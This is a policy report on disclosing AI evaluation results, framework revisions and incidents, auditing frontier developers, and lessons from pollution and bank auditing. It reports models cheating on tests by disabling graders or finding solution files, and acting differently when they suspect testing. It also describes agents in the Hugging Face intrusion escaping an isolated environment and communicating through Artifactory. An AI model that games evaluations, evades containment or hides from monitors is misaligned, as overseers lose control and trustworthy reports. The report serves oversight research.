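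Adapting the prompt creates a different problem, because a tester can keep adjusting it until the model does well on those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This rule of thumb works badly for small tests. If the developer of the coding model kept only 25 of its 100 tasks for the final run, a score of about 42% would have a confidence interval from roughly 25% to 61%. Developers that follow this advice need bigger tests, which cost more to write.

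The guidance asks testers to keep complete logs and record the model version, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), and whether safeguards were on. With these records, an auditor could tell whether a model scored low because it was weak or because it refused to answer. But the guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These often provide the best evidence about severe risks. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the network will now pay particular attention to agents.

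Developers also use evidence that doesn't fit easily into a table of scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. A company can show that a new model is weaker than one it already considers safe, that it lacks a particular skill attackers would need, or that novices with access to it do no better in a simulated attack than novices without it. The Forum argues that any method may be valid if it rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. Companies can still report the facts others need to examine that link. ISED warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming or limit innovation. A sensible format would therefore require a short list of facts and leave room for developers to explain unusual methods.

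### When a complete report still misleads

A small choice about a test's format can hide a real increase in a model's ability. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires them to find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to tell the models apart.

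There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier test to hide anything. It disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report appeared. A format that required developers to explain how a test differed from the standard version, and how this might affect the results, would have warned readers. But someone still had to run the other test to find the nine-point difference.

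Scores can also mislead when a developer has trained its model on the test's questions, deliberately or by accident. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. An independent body can keep some of the questions secret and compare the model's score on them with its score on the published ones. A much higher score on the published questions would suggest memorisation. ISED thinks a large proportion of the questions may need to stay secret, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training.

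The model can also cheat. NAAIMES lists cases of models searching for answers online, disabling the checks that grade their work, and finding solution files that testers left behind. Suppose the coding model solved 42 of 100 tasks but took 12 of those 42 answers from a file it found. It solved only 30 as intended, though finding the file may also show a skill useful to an attacker. A good report would give both totals, 42 and 30, and explain how testers looked for cheating.

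A harder problem is that a model may behave differently, for example more cautiously, when something in its input suggests a test. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES cautions that the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the test. A report can include the remarks testers find, but no format can make a company disclose an effect it doesn't know how to detect, so even a long and careful report doesn't prove that a model is safe.

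### How companies describe changes to their frameworks

Anyone who relies on a safety framework also needs to know when it changes. A company that revises its framework usually describes the changes in a changelog or blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many of the actual changes a reader could learn about from these accounts.

Twelve developers had published frameworks. Zhu collected every public version that could still be retrieved, 43 texts in all, along with each company's own account of its revisions. The main analysis covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each commitment from the older version to the newer one and coded it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 coded commitments.

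A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account. A change was "announced" if a reader would learn from the account that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining how the commitment changed. It was "silent" if the account didn't identify it at all.

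The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and did not announce 13. The rate of unannounced changes is 41% (13 ÷ 32) on the lenient measure and 75% (24 ÷ 32) on the strict measure, which also counts partially announced changes.

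Eight of the twelve pairs had an account to compare. The other four were from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Across the eight pairs, 64% of 392 material changes were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. For the roughly one-third of changes that were silent only on the strict measure, readers could learn roughly where to look but would have to find the change themselves.

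Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That figure alone is misleading because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. A company may have good reasons to weaken a commitment, such as dropping a test that no longer works, but outsiders can't judge those reasons if they don't know about the change.

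On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes left out entirely, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost all of the gap on the strict measure comes from partial announcements, where a company mentioned a changed commitment without making clear that it was now weaker or stronger. For example, Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In that version, it also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research, which now refers only to "historical rates".

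### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the uncertainty is in the coding. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did the first pass under Zhu's instructions, which is slightly awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed many of the codes, and other runs and versions of Claude recoded some or all of the material as a check. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the changes.

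The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the company had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, agreement on this question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they drew the line between "announced" and "partially announced" differently. Their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% using Zhu's codes for the same sample. The exact figure of 64% is therefore less certain than the finding that companies fail to announce a large share of changes clearly.

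The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company changes three related commitments and describes them together in one vague sentence, all three count as partially announced. Zhu repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, and the strict rate fell to 49%. The rate for individual commitments is more useful to someone checking one particular promise.

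### A duty to list changes

California already requires large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can apparently meet both duties with a general explanation of its new approach. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it made changes easier to follow.

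Longer explanations don't seem to solve the problem of unmentioned changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was giving up some commitments to pause. By the strict measure, it still did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The share of unmentioned changes was somewhat lower when companies listed more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

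Zhu therefore recommends requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also meet this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the revisions to its policy, but not for the largest. In the revision that Zhu examined, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written notes clearly announced only three. A short list is easier to use because redlines show minor corrections as prominently as dropped commitments, but a regulator could ask for both.

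This duty would barely restrict developers, because they could still weaken any commitment. Some might hesitate to make a sensible change if they had to label it a weakening, but they could give their reason beside the label, which is the purpose of California's justification. Companies would also have an incentive to call awkward changes immaterial. The AI Office could check for this, since it receives each new version of a signatory's framework and can compare the texts.

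Outsiders would also need access to old versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version number. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed changelog, but readers can't check it against the three earlier texts because the company has withdrawn them. An auditor who has only the latest version might not notice that a company deleted promises it was going to break, and might conclude that it kept them all.

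### Reporting incidents

Incident reports show regulators what happened, while test results and frameworks describe what a company expects to happen. Rules differ on which events companies must report.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **What to report** | Deaths and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of or tampering with model weights, or after loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls |
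| **Deadline** | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Who receives it** | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| **Later reports** | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer may amend its report |

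New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state, while California usually allows 15 days. A company operating in all three places could have three deadlines for the same event. It could report everywhere by the shortest deadline, but it would still have to decide separately whether each law requires a report.

The EU's incident report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the company's response and the root cause. California's shorter report covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The shorter form is quicker to complete in an emergency, but a regulator would have trouble using it to find the same weakness at another company.

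### How the authorities learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how these definitions work in practice. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. It ran them as agents in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full abilities. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the evaluation.

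The incident was public by 23 July. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI had declined to comment while others called for more transparency. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". The AI Office later sent OpenAI questions. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered the company's full technical report on 26 August, more than a month after the first announcement.

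If Benifei is right, the EU's reporting system failed in its purpose of giving the regulator an early, private report. The Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model. If that model had acted without GPT-5.6 Sol, the company would have had a stronger argument that it didn't need to report the incident to the EU.

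California's SB 53, by contrast, covers unreleased models, but most of its definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's models are not known to have injured anyone. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they used deception and how much the catastrophic risk had increased. A common definition that covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems by a developer's model, released or not, would avoid these arguments and would not require anyone to have been hurt.

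The case also shows why a single early report isn't enough. OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks. If the problem is a software flaw, other companies using Artifactory should repair it. But if models tend to break rules when a task is hard, every developer running similar tests has reason to worry, whatever software it uses. A company can correct its first explanation in the EU's updates and final report, while California leaves such corrections to the developer.

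There were also earlier signs. In May, OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage. Neither event seems to have caused harm that would clearly have required a report on its own, and the Code asks for information on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. Regulators could ask developers for a brief confidential note whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it. They would receive many notes about harmless events, and the AI Office's small staff could not investigate them all. But a note in May about the agents' messages might have led someone to ask what else the agents could reach through Artifactory.

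## What an auditor can conclude with and without a common standard

Anyone who reads a test result, a changelog or an incident report still has to trust the company that wrote it. An auditor can check these documents against the company's records, its models and what its staff say. What an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company lets them see and on the question they set out to answer.

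### Three questions for an audit

Auditors can most easily check whether a developer followed its own framework. They list what the company promised and look for evidence that it did each thing. If the company promised to test its models every three months, they can check the logs to see whether it did. This doesn't require agreement on what good risk management is, so auditors can do it today. But they can only check definite promises, and many frameworks leave important actions to the company's discretion.

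An auditor can also check whether a developer meets an outside standard, such as the EU Code's security goal for model weights. A developer could fail this check even if it has kept every promise it made. The auditor can apply the same goal to any number of developers and compare the results.

Most readers of an audit want to know whether the system is safe enough, which is the hardest question to answer. Answering it requires estimating the harm that remains after safeguards and setting a limit on acceptable harm. Researchers cannot yet make that estimate rigorously, and an auditor has no special authority to set the limit. For example, an auditor can report that skilled attackers got past the filters in two days, but someone else has to decide whether that is acceptable.

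In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to verify companies' claims and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They stress that this requires meaningful safety and security standards to audit against.

### Two developers that both pass

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, use the same test of 100 hacking tasks under the same conditions. Alder's framework requires filters, customer checks and tighter security for any model that scores at least 50%, while Birch's sets the threshold for the same safeguards at 70%. Each company then trains a model that scores 60%.

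Alder adds the safeguards, and Birch releases its model without them. Each company hires an auditor, who repeats the test, gets 60% again, reads the release records and correctly reports that the company followed its framework. A bank choosing between the two models would see two clean audits, although only Alder has added protection against criminals using its model for hacking.

The safer company could even get the worse result. If Alder promised ten safeguards and only nine were working on release day, it would fail its audit, while Birch would pass with none. Like SB 53's penalties, such audits would give companies a reason to promise less.

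With a common threshold of 50%, Birch's auditor would have to report that the model scored ten points above it and lacked the expected safeguards. The standard could use 50% only as a reference point for reports and let Birch explain why it waits until 70% to add those safeguards. Readers would then know that Birch's threshold is higher than the common one. Even without a common threshold, auditors can print the company's own threshold and the model's score beside their verdict so readers can interpret it.

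A badly chosen common threshold would hide the difference again. Suppose amateur criminals break into a practice network in 5% of attempts on their own, 8% with a model that scores 40%, and 30% with a model that scores 60%. Most of the added danger appears between those two scores. If the industry agreed on a threshold of 70%, both companies would pass, even if Alder dropped its safeguards. A threshold of 20% might catch nearly every recent model, so readers would learn little from knowing that a model had crossed it.

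The common test might also measure the wrong thing. A third developer, Cedar, could have a model that scores 45% on these short tasks but is unusually good at planning attacks that last for days. Cedar would pass at a threshold of 50%, even though its model might be the most dangerous of the three. If companies were free to choose their tests, one might include long attacks and discover the problem. A common standard should therefore let auditors add their own tests.

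### What each assurance level allows an auditor to say

One auditor might spend three weeks testing a model while another spends a year inside the company, and both might call their work an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. Each level gives auditors the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
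|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| **2: Moderate** | At least several months | Some access to the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; safety cases; interviews across departments | The company's test results held up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
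| **3: High** | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| **4: Very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

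An auditor at Level 1 mostly takes the company's word for anything the tests do not cover. At Level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and also checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Only auditors at Levels 3 and 4 set out to catch a company that is lying. Level 4 is strict enough that Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

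They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could be defined as those that have, within the past year, built a system less than three months behind the leader. In January 2026, they expected Level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

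The cost estimates for these audits are very uncertain. A Level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a yearly Level 2 audit for the large developers that state laws cover.

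The levels describe how certain an auditor can be, but they don't include a standard of good practice. A Level 4 audit could establish with near certainty that Birch kept to its threshold of 70%, but readers still wouldn't know whether 70% was sensible. The example conclusions for Levels 3 and 4 refer to an "agreed threshold" and "agreed restrictions", which someone would first have to agree on. A common set of levels would still be useful now, because it would stop a company from presenting three weeks of testing as proof that it has nothing to hide.

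Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which review AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. These contributors also know from experience what reviewers get access to.

### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditor might examine the main product and miss an internal research model with fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out when other software breaks the task into steps. Or the company might protect its public service but leave the servers that store the weights exposed.

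The Hugging Face intrusion, which mostly involved an unreleased research model, supports the case for a wider scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

A company-wide audit would cover the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal work that the company did not report. For example, if a company's chips could have done 100 units of work last year and its records account for only 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20. The gap might be idle time or poor bookkeeping, but it might also be an undisclosed training run.

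The parts of a company change at different speeds, so one yearly visit is not enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings that change daily. Each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stops being true.

Outside auditors cannot do all this alone, so they need a good internal audit team to build on. Internal auditors work for the company but should report to its board instead of to the managers they check. They can notice a loosened filter within days and follow up on last year's findings. Their reports also give the outside auditor specific claims to test. If internal audit reports that all 200 of last year's release decisions followed the rules, the outside auditor can re-examine 20 at random. If 20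 of the 200 had broken the rules, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one.

The public still has reason to want outside audits, because internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs. But a company without internal auditors has nobody whose job is to catch mistakes between outside audits.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

METR has done much of the early work inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR stated in the published report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

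*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two later steps towards embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure. METR published the results with some redactions.

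In July and August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's infrastructure. They also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published these limits with the findings. In October, METR reported finding new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's own monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

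These reviews found problems, but they covered only particular systems and a single incident. None checked whether a company had followed its whole framework or met a common safety standard. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

Companies have partly filled this gap themselves. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access too. Ten days after Amodei's essay, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay can prevent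 attackers from exploiting a flaw, but the company under review has written some of the rules for reviewing it.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and safety case documents.
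- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.
- Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

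On the scale of four assurance levels, this pilot is as long as a Level 1 audit and has some of the documents of a Level 2 audit. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how much the restrictions mattered. But if Transluce finds something alarming in an internal-only model, the public may not learn of it from the report.

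Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. The work covers training, testing and use inside OpenAI, and Apollo has the right to explain the work's limits in public. Within three weeks, the two sides disagreed about its scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. A common standard that defined the minimum scope of an embedded assessment would make it easier for outsiders to tell who was right.

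NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed it as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners. That assessment seems fair. The pilots should teach evaluators a lot, but OpenAI still decides how much they see.

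### Keeping secrets during an audit

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders this much access. An evaluator who works in the building might overhear plans for the next model or learn how the developer's engineers solve a problem, and later join a rival. An attacker who stole an evaluator's login might reach the model weights.

Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site can reduce the second danger, because the company does not have to send access credentials over the internet. Evaluators can use company laptops in a secure room, see only what employees doing similar work would see, and have their notes screened before they leave. A waiting period can keep them from moving straight to a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

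Some information may be too sensitive even for these arrangements. A company could show it to only part of the audit team, or the two sides could use a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, built by the organisation OpenMined, but only with small AI systems not in commercial use.

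Audits can also create records that a court could order a company to disclose. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear the same for an auditor's notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree in advance to warn the company of such a demand, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. They accept that developers will have to bear much of the remaining legal and reputational risk, because an audit has little value if its findings could never embarrass the company.

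An exit clause, one of the options listed, would undermine this purpose by letting a developer withdraw from a review before the evaluator publishes the findings. If three of ten reviews went badly and those three companies withdrew, the public would see seven reviews and no failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sought a say over what independent evaluators published, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law interviewed by Krywko, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

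A common rule could make redactions much less suspicious by letting a company withhold information while making it harder to hide that the information matters. Charnock and colleagues would let the company remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses to show something without a good reason, the auditor should count this against the company.

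### Audits in state law, and who could carry them out

Pilots depend on the company's consent, but from 2028 Illinois will require yearly audits of whether large developers publish and follow a framework. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also has rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the wording of the Illinois bill.

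Alder and Birch would both pass the Illinois audit. The audit should still expose broken promises, and if the published results are detailed enough, anyone could compare the two thresholds. An auditor could also report that a framework was too vague to audit, which might embarrass a company into being more precise.

California and Virginia have started with the auditors instead. Transparency Coalition reports that a new California law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verifiers. Another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. California is regulating AI auditors even though SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire them. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.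 Federal policy may increase demand for auditors sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

It is unclear whether enough auditors exist. METR carried out or took part in all the finished reviews described above, and is also one of OpenAI's four new assessors. Charnock and colleagues warn that the few qualified organisations may have to take staff away from research and testing models before release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model. He also says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people.

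Common methods and contract templates would reduce the work of setting up each audit, so the same experts could cover more companies. But lawmakers could worsen the shortage of experts by requiring more audits than they can do well. If ten developers need a yearly audit and only three organisations can do one well, some developers may hire a less capable one that mostly reads documents.

### What changed when polluters no longer chose their auditors

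The Indian state of Gujarat had clear standards, trained auditors and mandatory audits, and still got false reports. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report in a fixed format to the state regulator. The auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. An audit firm cannot work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

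In practice, plants could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to find out whether different incentives would produce more honest reports. They included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors, and randomly assigned half of them to a new system. The pollution limits stayed the same, but four other things changed:

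- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had the agency repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

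The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment is strong evidence that common criteria are not enough when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. If every AI developer had to add safeguards once its model scored 50% on a common hacking test, a regulator might see many scores just below that, such as 48%. An auditor could often get such a score without inventing it, by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools.

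The results may not carry over fully to AI. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. A judgement of an AI company's safety culture is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement, which a second agency can take again two weeks later. A non-profit research group that depends on its reputation may also resist pressure better than a firm that sells $200 reports.

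AI companies can also influence auditors without paying them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in 2027 for a more thorough assessment, and OpenAI controls what Transluce can see. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also grow reluctant to criticise them, which Edwards calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor's independence therefore depends on its access and working arrangements as well as its fees.

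Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor only at Level 3 and above, although they want to explore other ways of paying auditors sooner. The Gujarat results suggest requiring this earlier, at the levels companies can reach now. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors. A state could instead charge each developer a fixed fee, choose the auditor from a register, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests.

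Random assignment would be difficult while there are so few auditors, and each new team would need time to learn a company's systems. Having a second team repeat some of the tests would be easier to start with. With ten audits a year and a 20% chance of a recheck for each, that team would recheck about two.

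## What common rules did in banking, accounting and vehicle testing

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors but not the pollution limits, so it doesn't show what happens when firms measure danger by their own methods or when they must all use the same one. Three other industries have tried both. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and researchers have compared those estimates with what borrowers later did. Many countries adopted the same accounting standards at about the same time, but only some of them also changed how they enforced the rules. European car makers all had to use the same fixed laboratory test for decades, while their customers found out how much fuel the cars used on the road.

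### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the minimum. The bank multiplies the value of each loan or other asset by a risk weight, and its capital must be at least 8% of the total, called its risk-weighted assets.

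Regulators used to fix all the weights. This was simple, but a safe company and a risky one could have the same weight, so banks had a reason to lend to the risky one at a higher interest rate. In 2007, new rules known as Basel II let banks choose between two approaches. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of €100 million to a company without a credit rating still had a weight of 100% and required €8 million of capital. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated the chance that the borrower would default within a year and entered this estimate in a common formula. If the estimate was 0.38%, the bank needed only about €5.2 million. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and banks had to check it every year against actual defaults.

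A frontier developer whose own evaluation determines whether it must add safeguards is in a similar position to a bank whose own risk estimates set its capital requirement. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether German banks' estimates were accurate. Supervisors approved the banks' models in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans for which its estimate set the capital requirement and others for which it did not yet. The study covers loans from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 German banks that adopted the model-based approach.

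| | Loans where the bank's estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated the chance of default only on loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. The two groups of borrowers might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed in the same year from two banks, one whose estimate set its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not. For the same company, the estimates that set capital were 22 to 29% lower.

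The errors were also proportionally largest for the safest borrowers, where the common formula is steepest and a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did, almost nine times as many. In the quarter they rated riskiest, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less spare capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with more. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans.

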